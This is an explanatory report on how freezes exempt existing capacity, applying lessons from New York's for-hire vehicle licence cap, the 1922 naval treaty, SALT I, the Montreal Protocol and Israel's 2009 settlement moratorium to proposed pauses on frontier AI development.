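# Exempting existing capacity from a pause on AI development: grandfathering and natural growth clauses

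## What a freeze stops and what it leaves in place

A pause on AI development is a law, treaty or voluntary commitment under which developers stop building more capable AI systems for a time. Proposals usually cover frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a ban on training above a fixed size. The treaty is meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every cognitive task) until someone knows how to do it safely.

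When a pause on AI development began, companies would already be running models, buildings would be under construction and chips would be in private hands, and the drafters would have to decide what happens to all of it. Governments face the same problem when they stop the building of warships or houses, or the licensing of new taxis. Grandfathering lets activity that existed at a set date continue under the old rules. A natural growth clause also lets that activity expand during the freeze, either at what the drafters call its normal rate or within set bounds. A town that stops issuing taxi licences but lets owners keep their existing ones is grandfathering them. If it also lets each taxi company add cars as fast as it did in earlier years, it is allowing natural growth.

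### Stocks and flows

A freeze can apply to a stock, the amount of something that exists, or to a flow, the amount added in a given period. Suppose a town has 1,000 taxi licences, of which 40 lapse each year, and has been issuing 60 new ones a year. Three policies could each be called a freeze. Capping the total at 1,000 leaves room for 40 new licences a year. Banning new licences reduces the total to 960 after one year and 920 after two. Holding new licences at 60 a year lets the total rise to 1,020 after one year and keep rising.

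New York City Council's *L.L. 2018/147* (2018) barred the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission from issuing new licences for for-hire vehicles, the class that includes Uber and Lyft cars, for 12 months, but required it to keep renewing licences already in force. Wheelchair-accessible cars were exempt from the ban, though this wasn't grandfathering, because the exemption depended on the kind of car and not on when it arrived. The commission later extended the ban, and the number of licences fell as some lapsed. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *August 2020 FHV License Review Report and Determination* (2020) lists 120,126 active licences in August 2019 and 110,430 a year later. The pandemic probably explains part of the fall, since renewals dropped sharply from March 2020.

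### The choices in every exemption

Whoever writes an exemption has to settle eight points, and New York's freeze gives an example of nearly all of them.

The *cut-off date* decides whether something counts as existing. New York's city council approved the law on 8 August 2018. That day, the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission told anyone who wanted a licence for an ordinary car to apply before the law took effect (*Industry Notice #18-11*, 2018). The mayor signed the law on 14 August, and the Commission set the cut-off at 5 p.m. that day (*Industry Notice #18-12*, 2018).

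A deadline announced in advance makes people apply sooner. In October 2023 the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission reopened licensing to electric cars, a drivers' group sued, and a judge ordered the commission to stop taking applications at 9 a.m. on Monday 13 November. The commission promised in *New Electric Vehicle License Applications Will Be Put on Hold Pending Outcome* (2023) to process applications that arrived before then. The afternoon after the order, a reporter for The City (2023), a local news site, found dozens of drivers hurrying to file at a brokerage in Queens. Streetsblog NYC (2023) reported 1,746 applications up to then. The commission's chair, David Do, later gave higher figures at a public hearing: about 2,500 in the four weeks before the order and about 7,500 in the last 96 hours, according to the transcript on citymeetings.nyc (2024). By his count, three quarters of the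 applications came in the final four days, though his numbers are round and many of those drivers would presumably have applied later anyway.

*Unfinished work* is whatever people have started but not completed by the cut-off. In 2018, the old rules applied to a car if the dispatch company behind it had filed its "base affirmation", the first step of an application, before 5 p.m. The council also let drivers get a new licence if they had already signed a lease of at least two years with an option to buy the vehicle. The commission judged those cases individually, based on documents.

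The *baseline* is the recorded quantity against which officials measure later growth. New York's law did not specify one. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2023) later described licences as frozen at slightly above 115,000, roughly 5,000 below its own count for August 2019. Queued applications and exempt cars may account for some of the gap. The discrepancy did little harm because the rule was to issue no more ordinary licences. If the law had instead capped the total or allowed a fixed percentage of growth each year, a dispute over the starting figure would have affected about 5,000 cars.

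The *unit of account* is what the freeze counts, and New York counted licences. Between August 2019 and February 2020, with the ban in force, daily trips by the big app services rose 15 per cent across the city and 17 per cent in the central business district, while waiting times got shorter. The commission attributed this to more efficient use of the existing cars, which seems right, but anyone who wanted fewer car trips in the centre needed a freeze on something other than licences.

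A *modification rule* sets how much an exempt item may change before it counts as new. A *replacement rule* sets whether the owner may replace it when it wears out, and with what. New York let taxi licence holders renew their licences and replace their cars with any new vehicle that met the standard requirements. Because the exemption attached to the licence, changes to the car hardly mattered. A town that exempted the cars would have to decide whether a taxi with a new engine and two extra seats still counts as the old taxi. If it also forbade replacement, the exemption would amount to a gradual ban as the cars wore out.

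A freeze can outlast its planned *expiry*. New York's ban was to last 12 months, but the commission extended it in August 2019 and added an exception for electric cars, which it removed in June 2021 (NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission, 2024). In February 2026, seven and a half years after the mayor signed the ban, the commission was offering new licences only for wheelchair-accessible cars (NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission, 2026). However, if developers are confident that nobody will renew a freeze, they could spend it preparing for a burst of work afterwards, as Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He suggests a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

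Finally, someone has to monitor a freeze. The council asked for a report every three months in the first year. After that, the commission reviewed the freeze every six months and later once a year, looking at congestion, driver pay, lapsed licences and service outside the centre. The commission could count licences easily because it issues them and its register shows every addition. Much of what a pause on AI would cover has no such register.

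### What AI developers make, and with what

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an answer. A training run is a computation that sets or changes those numbers. Developers begin with pretraining, a general stage in which the model learns patterns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Post-training is any later training, for instance to make the model follow instructions or write better code. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers, and it does not change the parameters.

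All of this work runs on AI chips, specialised processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defines compute as the processing power needed to train or run a model. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic steps in the computation. The speed of a chip is measured in FLOP/s, the number of operations it performs per second.

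In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues rate one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, at 989 trillion operations per second. A data centre with 5,000 H100-equivalents has the computing speed of 5,000 H100s, whatever chips it uses. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). That would take a single H100 some 128 years at its full rated speed. Ten thousand H100s would take under five days at that speed, but longer in practice because chips rarely reach it.

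A freeze on chips runs into a form of the taxi town's difficulty. Installed chips are a stock, and the operations they perform are a flow that continues as long as the power is on. If governments freeze the number of chips, owners can keep training models on them. Governments could also cap the size of each training run, but Finke doubts that this alone would halt progress, because better data and algorithms let developers get more out of the same FLOP. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, after one year a fixed cap would permit what had previously taken three times as much compute. The range is also so wide that it is hard to predict what a cap would hold back.

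### What a pause would find in existence

On the day a pause on frontier AI took effect, there would already be finished models, training runs under way, installed chips, and capacity still under construction or on order.

A finished model is a set of files and is easy to copy. Barnett puts the parameters of the leading open models, which anyone may download, at around one terabyte. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the most common type of AI chip), but a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it. If a government ordered a company to delete a model, other governments could not be sure that every copy was gone, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Drafters therefore have more control over how a finished model is used and altered than over whether it exists. They can set rules on who may run it and how much post-training makes it a new model. Barnett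 would permit inference on today's systems because he thinks they are not catastrophically dangerous. He would treat a model able to automate AI research differently, since running it could speed up the search for better algorithms without another large training run.

Stopping a training run partway through still leaves the developer with checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during the run, and a late checkpoint may already be a capable model. The drafters therefore have to say whether the developer may finish the run and, if not, whether it may keep the checkpoints, use them, or resume the run when the pause ends. A developer in the middle of a run also has a great deal of work at stake and nothing yet to sell from it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for contractual checks on AI laboratories, concedes that when a stop threatens years of work, a laboratory can withdraw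 from the contract, restructure, or move the work somewhere the contract doesn't apply.

The same installed chips can serve customers, which is permitted, and train a model, which is forbidden, so permission to keep them means little until inspectors can tell the two uses apart. Barnett hopes monitoring will make this possible. As a last resort, he writes, states might power their chips off and let rivals inspect them, which would also end the economic benefit of inference. Inspectors need to find the chips first. Most of the world's AI computing capacity sits in relatively few large data centres, but smuggled chips may leave no formal record, and governments may refuse to open military sites. Chips also go out of date. An owner who replaces each old chip with a faster one increases total computing speed without increasing the number of chips. A replacement rule that counts chips would allow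 this growth, while one that caps capacity in H100-equivalents would not.

An exemption for existing capacity has to specify whether capacity under construction or on order counts. According to Finke, the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, and the fastest completed build-out of a frontier facility so far took about 4 months. Sites begun shortly before a cut-off could therefore open well within the first year of a pause. A baseline that counts only working chips would strand those projects. If signed contracts count, companies would have a reason to sign more during negotiations, much as New York's drivers rushed to file. Barnett expects that states might similarly stockpile chips before a ban. He also argues that new chips are considerably easier to track than chips already sold, because a small number of factories make virtually all the advanced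 ones. That would make limits on future deliveries easier to verify than limits on the installed stock.

### Reasons for exempting, and against

The reliance argument for an exemption is that companies and their customers signed contracts and spent money under rules that allowed it, so changing the rules afterward is unfair. Barnett also expects that continued inference on existing systems would reduce both the material losses and the political difficulty of restraint. In a treaty, an exemption can help win the consent of the states with the most chips, without which the treaty would fail. Scher and colleagues, including Barnett, say they left existing chips in place as a compromise between political viability and efficacy. But an exemption rewards whoever moved early, and economists add that it can shelter incumbents from new competitors. It may also leave the danger in place. Scher and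 colleagues acknowledge that a country with its chips intact could break the agreement and try for superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to respond. If governments had instead decommissioned the chips and their supply chain, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They expect strong verification, and governments willing to enforce it, to make up for the shorter warning.

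## Arms and ozone treaties: how frozen quantities were defined and what still grew

Governments have made similar compromises in treaties on warships, nuclear missiles and ozone-depleting chemicals, and at least one draft AI agreement uses these treaties as precedents. The most important signatories already had much of what the treaties would limit, so much of the drafting dealt with what each could keep, finish and replace.

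### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty limiting capital ships, meaning battleships and other large warships with heavy guns. The text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) lists by name the 70 capital ships the five navies could keep: 18 American, 22 British and 10 for each of the others. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their other capital ships, "built or building". The table of American ships to scrap, which the National Library of New Zealand reproduces, gives the *Maine*'s age as 20 and the *Michigan*'s as 13. It gives zero for the *Washington*, the *South Dakota* and the *Indiana* because they were unfinished.

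Listing the ships avoids having to decide when an unfinished hull counts as a ship. The exceptions were just as specific. The United States could complete two more ships of the *West Virginia* class if it then scrapped the *North Dakota* and the *Delaware*. Britain could build two new ships of up to 35,000 tons each if it then scrapped four. The new ships were bigger than the ones they replaced, so American tonnage rose from 500,650 to 525,850 while the number of ships stayed at 18.

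The treaty also set long-run ceilings on replacement tonnage, separate from the baseline, of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Even after its swap, Britain would be about 34,000 tons over its ceiling and would come down only as new ships replaced old ones. Japan's naval minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a smaller ceiling partly because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet in return, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

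A navy could replace a capital ship 20 years after its completion, and could start building the successor after 17. Apart from a few ships named in the treaty, nobody could start a replacement before 12 November 1931, ten years after the conference opened. The navy had to begin disabling the old ship by the day the new one was complete, and finish scrapping it within 18 months. In the meantime, navies could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each ship, but most could not alter the side armour or the main guns. France and Italy had more latitude, and Britain could finish a refit of the *Renown* that it had already begun. The treaty also froze naval bases in parts of the Pacific, under a vaguer rule that permitted whatever repair and replacement of worn-out equipment was "customary" in peacetime.

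The treaty provided for no inspectors. Each government promised to tell the others which ships it was replacing, when it laid each keel, and how large the new ship was. Governments had to measure future ships by a common standard, "standard displacement", which leaves out fuel. Finished ships kept their national ratings, so officials measured the baseline and later additions differently.

Some of the unfinished hulls survived as aircraft carriers. The treaty limited a carrier to 27,000 tons, but each power could build two of up to 33,000 tons, and to save money it could use hulls that it would otherwise have scrapped. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, lists the resulting ships as the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the Japanese *Akagi* and *Kaga*. The American pair had begun as battlecruisers, fast capital ships with lighter armour. The carriers counted against a total, and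 two of the largest size would have used up 66,000 of Japan's 81,000 tons. But the drafters had raised the size limit to accommodate existing hulls, and the labour and steel already spent on a forbidden kind of ship went into a permitted kind. In the Pacific war twenty years later, carriers mattered more than the battleships that the treaty had listed.

The larger gap was in cruisers, which the treaty limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, but not in number. A navy that could start almost no battleships for ten years could still order as many cruisers as its government would pay for. Navies designed ships to fit the limit, and Naval Gazing identifies the *Pensacola* as the first American "treaty cruiser". In the London treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to cap their total cruiser tonnage as well, which suggests that they had come to see the lack of a cap as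 a problem. It is hard to say how much of the cruiser building the 1922 treaty caused, because navies had uses for cruisers anyway. The London treaty also covered countries that put off replacing a ship. Under the text on NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, a country that delayed kept its right to a new ship and could keep the old one until it was replaced.

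### The SALT I freeze of 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union ran from November 1969 to May 1972. They produced a treaty on missile defences and an Interim Agreement capping long-range missile forces, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains. The Interim Agreement was to last five years and counted launchers, meaning the underground silos that hold intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and the tubes that hold missiles on submarines. The negotiators presumably counted launchers rather than the weapons inside them because satellites can photograph silos and submarine yards.

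The freeze on land-based missiles had two cut-off dates. The *Interim Agreement* (Federation of American Scientists, 1972) barred both sides from starting new fixed launchers after 1 July 1972, while an agreed statement let them complete launchers "under active construction" on 26 May, the day they signed. This left unclear whether a silo begun in June was allowed. The delegations had also agreed to take no action that the agreement would prohibit once in force, but this did not resolve the question, because the agreement itself set the July date.

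The agreement has no baseline figure for land-based missiles. A NATO paper published by the Bulgarian Ministry of Foreign Affairs puts the resulting ceilings at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The American number had not changed since 1967. Soviet ICBMs rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks, according to Russian Life (2007), so the side that kept building until the cut-off got the larger allowance. The figures do not show whether the talks sped up the Soviet programme or merely overlapped with it.

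The submarine rules were more precise. A protocol set the United States' baseline at 656 launchers and its ceiling at 710, on 44 modern submarines. The Soviet Union's baseline was 740 and its ceiling 950, on 62 modern submarines. To go above its baseline, a side had to retire an equal number of pre-1964 ICBM launchers or tubes on older submarines. For the United States, that meant giving up 54 old ICBM launchers in exchange for 54 submarine tubes (Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

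The Soviet baseline of 740 was derived partly from the ceiling of 950. A U.S. State Department message from May 1972 calls the baseline a "relatively safe arbitrary figure" and shows how it was calculated. American intelligence was confident that the Soviet Union had 209 old ICBM launchers to trade in. Officials subtracted these from 950 to get 741, which they rounded to 740. In Moscow, the Soviet side gave a different figure of 768, based on 48 submarines with 16 launchers each. With a baseline of 768, the Soviet Union would have had to retire 182 old launchers to reach the ceiling, instead of 210. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, replied that the difficulty was political rather than arithmetical, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations*.

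Part of the difficulty was deciding when a submarine was under construction. On 3 May the American delegation proposed counting launchers on any submarine on building ways, in a launch basin, fitting out or on sea trials. The Soviet delegation had not accepted this when the State Department sent its message, and the signed documents contain no such definition. The definition mattered less once both sides had written the figures 656 and 740 into the protocol.

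They also disagreed about whose submarines to count. The Soviet delegation declared that if America's NATO allies enlarged their submarine fleets during the freeze, the Soviet Union could add submarines to match. The Americans rejected this twice, the second time on the day the agreement was signed.

The companion treaty on missile defences was harsher on unfinished work. According to the U.S. Army's *SMDC history SALT agreements signed*, US defense secretary Melvin Laird ordered construction of a defence site in Montana to stop and kept only the one in North Dakota, which was about 80 per cent complete. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* reports that the United States finished that site, then mothballed it in 1975 because it cost too much.

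Within the launcher limits, both sides could modernise and replace their missiles, but neither could convert a launcher for light or older missiles into one for modern heavy missiles, or enlarge a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 per cent. The delegations never agreed on what made a missile heavy, so the Americans issued their own definition and stated that they expected the Soviet Union to take account of it. The silo rule also allowed substantial growth, because a silo 15 per cent wider and 15 per cent deeper has about 52 per cent more volume. The later SALT II treaty, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, capped the increase in volume itself at 32 per cent. This equals the increase from making a silo 15 per cent wider and no deeper, though each side could choose how to divide it between width and depth.

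The agreement put no limit on warheads. Around 1972 the United States was fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. It had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine-launched missiles, 1,710 in all. If each carried three warheads instead of one, they could strike 5,130 targets instead of 1,710, and the count under the agreement would not change.

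Later in the decade, commentators often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of America's 1,054 ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of its own 1,400. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) disputes the danger, but the figures make sense only if each Soviet missile carried several warheads. The 210 missiles would have had to destroy about 950 silos, or four to five each. With single warheads, they could have hit a fifth of the American force at most. *SALT Treaties* attributes the failure to slow the deployment of offensive missiles chiefly to the lack of any limit on MIRVs.

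Counting warheads would have captured more of the growth, though not all of it. James Schlesinger, the American defense secretary in the mid-1970s, thought the MIRVed Poseidon submarine missile a poor weapon because its warheads were too weak and inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos. According to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, he wanted the talks to correct an American disadvantage in throw weight, the payload a missile can carry. The negotiators did extend the count, and by November 1975 their draft of the next treaty, *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, had a separate article limiting MIRVs.

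Each side checked the other with what the agreement calls "national technical means", chiefly satellites. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal launchers, and they could raise complaints in a joint commission. This worked fairly well for the replacement rule. The Soviet Union was due to finish dismantling 67 old ICBM launchers by early October 1976. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* counted at least 39 as fully dismantled and another 20 as almost done; the other eight were further behind. It was harder to tell what a new structure was for. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, by a critic of the agreements, lists newly built Soviet silos as an alleged breach of the ban on new launchers, but notes that they were also described as launch control facilities.

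### The Montreal Protocol of 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, destroy the stratospheric ozone that screens out most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, governments agreed to freeze CFCs and then cut them. The freeze applied to a flow, the amount each country made and used per year. Under the text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), industrial countries had to hold their production and consumption of five CFCs at or below the 1986 level from July 1989. The limit fell to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. Halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, were only frozen, starting in 1992.

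The Montreal Protocol weighted each chemical by the damage it does to the ozone layer. To find its total, a country multiplied the tonnes of each substance by its ozone-depleting potential and added up the results. CFC-11 and CFC-12 have a potential of 1.0, and CFC-113 has 0.8, so a country that gave up 100 tonnes of CFC-11 could make 125 tonnes of CFC-113 instead. Output by weight could therefore grow without increasing the estimated harm. The SALT negotiators had no comparable weighting, and their agreement counted each launcher as one regardless of what its missile could do.

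Countries could exceed the production limits, mainly to supply developing countries. The allowance was 10 per cent of a country's 1986 production during the freeze and 15 per cent from July 1998. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, told the Los Angeles Times that the 50 per cent cut was therefore really a 35 per cent cut (*46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*).

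Article 2(6) dealt with unfinished plants. A country could add the output of a new plant to its 1986 production if the plant met these conditions:

- The country was not using the protocol's special terms for developing countries.
- The plant was under construction, or under contract, before 16 September 1987.
- National legislation had provided for it before 1 January 1987.
- Its builders completed it by 31 December 1990.
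- Its output did not take the country's consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person a year.

The country also had to notify the protocol's secretariat no later than the time it made the addition.

Adding the output to the baseline let the plant open and raised the country's production limit at every later stage, though the cuts also applied to the exempt output. Suppose a country produced 100 units in 1986 and a qualifying plant added 20. Its limit would be 120 during the freeze, then 96, then 60. Without the clause, it would have been 100, 80 and 50.

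The condition on legislation was a good defence against a rush. New plants counted only if they had a basis in legislation by 1 January 1987, eight and a half months before the signing, so a government could not gain capacity by rushing in orders during the last weeks of the talks, as New York's drivers had rushed in applications.

The clause names no country, but the Los Angeles Times reported that it would let the Soviet Union complete CFC plants then under construction. The clause's conditions fit the Soviet case, since the Soviet government put its industrial projects into national plans and the plan then running ended in 1990. The Soviet Union had been a difficult partner in the talks. At the first session, in December 1986, it proposed limits based on each country's population (UNEP, *USSR Proposal for Article II*, 1986). Benedick (2005), the protocol's chief American negotiator, told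 a US Senate committee that the Soviet Union, like Europe and Japan, had been firmly opposed to controls.

The ceiling of 0.5 kilograms per person may not have constrained the Soviet Union much. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald, 1989), a report for the US Department of Energy, estimates that the country consumed 38,510 tonnes of the two main CFCs in 1975, or about 0.15 kilograms per person for a population of around 250 million. Consumption had probably grown by 1987, and the estimate omits other CFCs, but the total would have had to more than triple to reach the ceiling.

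Developing countries got something closer to a natural growth clause. A country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year could delay each of the controls by ten years and increase its consumption up to that amount. Its baseline would be its average for 1995 to 1997, or 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower. Because the baseline years were still to come, a country had some reason to use more during them, although the cap limited how much it could gain.

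The past baseline had the opposite effect on industrial countries. McDonald reports that the companies in an industry survey raised their combined output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 from 749,000 tonnes in 1986 to 807,000 in 1987, or 7.7 per cent. American and European output grew by less than 2 per cent, and output elsewhere by 36 per cent. A 1987 baseline would have included that growth in the producing countries' allowances. Production also moved towards chemicals the protocol did not list. McDonald expected output of HCFC-22, a leading substitute, to grow substantially. The substitutes were part of the plan, unlike the cruisers, since the protocol required its parties to help developing countries obtain safer alternatives.

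Countries reported their own figures to the secretariat. They had to submit data for 1986 within three months of joining, or best estimates where they had none, and annual data after that. According to McDonald, the secretariat kept the data confidential, so outsiders could not check a country's claim. Reporting also failed for the Soviet Union, the country Article 2(6) was written for, and an exemption that adds to a baseline is hard to audit when the baseline data are incomplete. The Soviet Union joined in November 1988, and Russia later took over its obligations. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman 1996) notes that in March 1996 the protocol's compliance committee was still asking Russia for production and consumption figures for "1986 and later years".

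By then the parties had tightened the protocol several times and added more chemicals. The amended text in the University of Oslo's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* shows that they kept the clause for unfinished plants through an early round of amendments and extended it to a second list of substances. In May 1995 Russia announced that it could not end production of certain substances by 1 January 1996, as the revised protocol required. Donors later paid Russian producers to close their factories. The head of the UN Environment Programme expected the closures to remove half the world's capacity for making CFCs and halons, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*. Article 2(6) is probably not to blame for Russia's failure to meet the deadline, since Werksman describes the obligations growing as the Soviet and then the Russian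 economy collapsed.

### Whether stricter terms would have worked better

The treaty texts and later records are good evidence of how drafters defined existing capacity and which kinds of capacity grew afterward. They are much weaker evidence of whether the exemptions were a mistake, because nobody can observe how the same states would have acted under a treaty without exemptions.

The closest thing to such a comparison is a forecast in *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American briefing notes from the month the Interim Agreement was signed. They estimate that the Soviet Union was building eight or nine submarines a year and could have 80 to 85 modern ones within five years. The agreement allowed 62, so on those figures it prevented 18 to 23 submarines, even with its generous replacement rule. But the notes argue for the agreement, and they assume that the Soviet Union would otherwise have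 kept building at the same rate. They concede that it may not have intended to increase its number of land-based missiles, in which case the freeze on new silos changed little.

Whether Article 2(6) of the Montreal Protocol was better for the ozone layer than no exemption depends on whether the Soviet Union would have joined without it. Its earlier opposition suggests that it might have stayed out, leaving all its production uncontrolled, which would have been worse than the few extra plants the article allowed. But the protocol also barred members from importing CFCs from non-members and, within a few years, products containing them, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to join on stricter terms.

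## Natural growth in the Israeli settlement freeze

Israel's ten-month freeze on settlement building ran from November 2009 to September 2010. Quarterly figures are available for the periods before, during and after it, which the arms and ozone treaties mostly lack. The dispute behind the freeze also made "natural growth" a diplomatic term. The settlements are Israeli towns and villages in the West Bank, which Israel captured in 1967 and Palestinians want for a state. Human Rights Watch (2010) calls building there illegal under the law of occupation, a view that most governments share and Israel rejects.

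### From the Mitchell Report to the demand of 2009

In 2001 the Sharm el-Sheikh Fact-Finding Committee, an international committee led by former US senator George Mitchell, reported on the violence that had broken out the previous autumn. It recommended that Israel freeze all settlement activity, "including the 'natural growth' of existing settlements". According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, Israel had agreed not to build new settlements but reserved the right to expand existing ones for "natural population growth". Ariel Sharon, the prime minister, rejected the recommendation because earlier accords had not required a full freeze.

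The Roadmap, a peace plan that the United States, Russia, the European Union and the United Nations drew up in 2003, kept the wording. The text in Dawn's *‘Roadmap’ for Middle East* calls on Israel to freeze all settlement activity "(including natural growth of settlements)" and dismantle outposts built since March 2001. Sharon's government attached 14 reservations, including a rejection of the freeze, according to the Economic Cooperation Foundation's *Road Map for Peace*.

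Israeli officials later said that the Bush administration had privately agreed to looser terms that let Israel build inside the existing construction lines of settlements. American officials from the period disagreed about whether there had been a firm agreement. The Obama administration did not consider itself bound by one, and in 2009 Secretary of State Hillary Clinton called on Israel to freeze all settlement construction (The Jerusalem Post (2009)).

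Palestinian negotiators wanted a freeze to cover planning, land allocation and permits, and to stop settlers moving in. In a paper on the Jewish Virtual Library site, they list "natural growth" and "no new settlements" among the loopholes of earlier freezes. Another Palestinian paper there argues that partial freezes in the 1990s led to record settlement growth (Jewish Virtual Library (2007)). Housing starts rose from 1,630 in 1997 to 4,683 in 2000, according to the site's yearly table, but this doesn't show that the partial freezes caused the increase.

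### Four readings of the same term

The Mitchell Report and the Roadmap used "natural growth" without defining it. The term could mean births within existing families, all population growth including people who move in, building inside the built-up line, or building anywhere inside the municipal limits.

Suppose a town has 10,000 people, living four to a home. Each year it has 300 more births than deaths, and 200 more people move in than leave. There are empty plots for 400 homes inside the line around its outermost houses, and room for 4,600 more between that line and the municipal limits. The four readings would permit these numbers of new homes:

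| Reading of "natural growth" | First ten months | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Births minus deaths | 62 | 750 |
| Births minus deaths, plus net migration | 104 | 1,250 |
| Building inside the built-up line | 400 | 400 |
| Building inside the municipal limits | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Counting births is the strictest rule over ten months, but the built-up line is stricter over ten years because it sets a fixed total, while births keep adding to the allowance. This is true only if officials draw the line on a map at the start, because the rule limits very little if each new house at the edge moves the line outwards. Counting births can also be stricter than the table suggests, since a newborn needs a bedroom rather than a separate home. The strictest version of that rule would let families extend their houses and build nothing else.

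In practice, much of the settlements' growth came from migration. According to a 2003 press report, reposted by If Americans Knew, a group critical of American support for Israel, the West Bank and Gaza gained 12,000 new settlers in the previous year, more than 40 per cent of whom had moved from elsewhere. In the same report, Israel's housing ministry described its building as serving the settlements' "needs and natural growth". Dawn reported that Ma'aleh Adumim, then the largest settlement in the West Bank, expected its population to double in five years. That is about 15 per cent a year, five times the growth from births in the example, so most of it would have had to come from people moving in.

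### What the moratorium exempted

Benjamin Netanyahu, who became prime minister in March 2009, was willing to pause new permits but not work on homes already being built, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Peace Now*. On 25 November he announced a ten-month suspension of new permits and new construction in the West Bank. In *Statement by PM Netanyahu on the Cabinet Decision to suspend new construction*, Netanyahu (2009) said he hoped the suspension would help start peace talks.

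The freeze let builders continue work on about 3,000 homes and on public buildings such as synagogues and schools, and it excluded East Jerusalem (The Forward's *Israel’s Security Cabinet Votes for Partial Settlement Freeze*). Palestinians objected to that exclusion (Ramirez, *Israeli PM Declares Settlement Freeze*, 2009). Mitchell, by then the American envoy, called the offer "more than any Israeli government has done before" (ABC News' *Israel Offers 10-Month Settlement Freeze*, 2009), but it fell short of what his own committee had recommended in 2001.

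The cut-off was 26 November, the day the army issued the order. *Israel Begins Ten-Month Settlement Freeze* (Lazaroff and Keinon, 2009) reports that Ehud Barak, the defence minister, suspended permits for projects where contractors had not yet broken ground. In practice the test was stricter, and only buildings with a poured concrete foundation could continue. According to the US Embassy in Tel Aviv's *Construction Moratorium* (2010), the mayor of Beitar Illit, a large settlement, told American diplomats that preparing the rocky ground for a foundation could account for up to 30 per cent of construction costs. A builder could therefore have spent that much and still have had to stop.

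Permit holders who lost money could claim compensation. The finance ministry initially set aside 30 million shekels, but likely losses were estimated in a parliamentary subcommittee at 500 million and possibly 1 billion. High Court judges complained that the order gave no clear criteria for claims, as Izenberg reported in the Jerusalem Post. The court later upheld the freeze (Glickman, in *High Court*).

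The government also exempted some homes that failed the foundation test. Just before the freeze, it approved 492 homes that builders could start during the freeze, and it later added 112 in Beitar Illit, according to Peace Now's *Eight months into the settlement freeze* (2010). Peace Now is an Israeli group that opposes the settlements and monitors building in them. Barak also approved 28 new public buildings, mostly for education.

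The modification rule changed within six weeks. The settler news site Israel National News complained that the order forbade even enclosing a porch or adding a floor. On 7 January 2010 the army amended it to allow repairs and extensions that did not create a separate dwelling, which is close to the strictest reading of natural growth as births. A lawyer explained on the property site Buy It In Israel (2010) that the amendment excluded owners who had already begun the work without a permit. The amendment also let local councils process new applications up to the last step, so that permits could be ready when the freeze ended.

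### Inspection and violations

Barak said his ministry had photographed the settlements from the air to document existing construction (The Jerusalem Post's *West Bank settlement permits banned*). This gave inspectors a baseline that did not depend on builders' accounts. The Jerusalem Post's Tovah Lazaroff reported that the order also transferred the power to issue permits from the settlements' councils to the Civil Administration, the Israeli military body that runs civilian affairs in the West Bank. Its inspectors then visited every settlement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *CBS report* (2010).

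In May 2010 the authorities demolished several buildings in the settlement of Hashmonaim. Buy It In Israel's lawyer thought the speed of the demolitions suggested discrimination, but conceded that ordinary procedures would have brought offenders to trial only after the ten-month freeze ended. Any short freeze has this problem, because a builder who can delay enforcement until it ends can keep the building.

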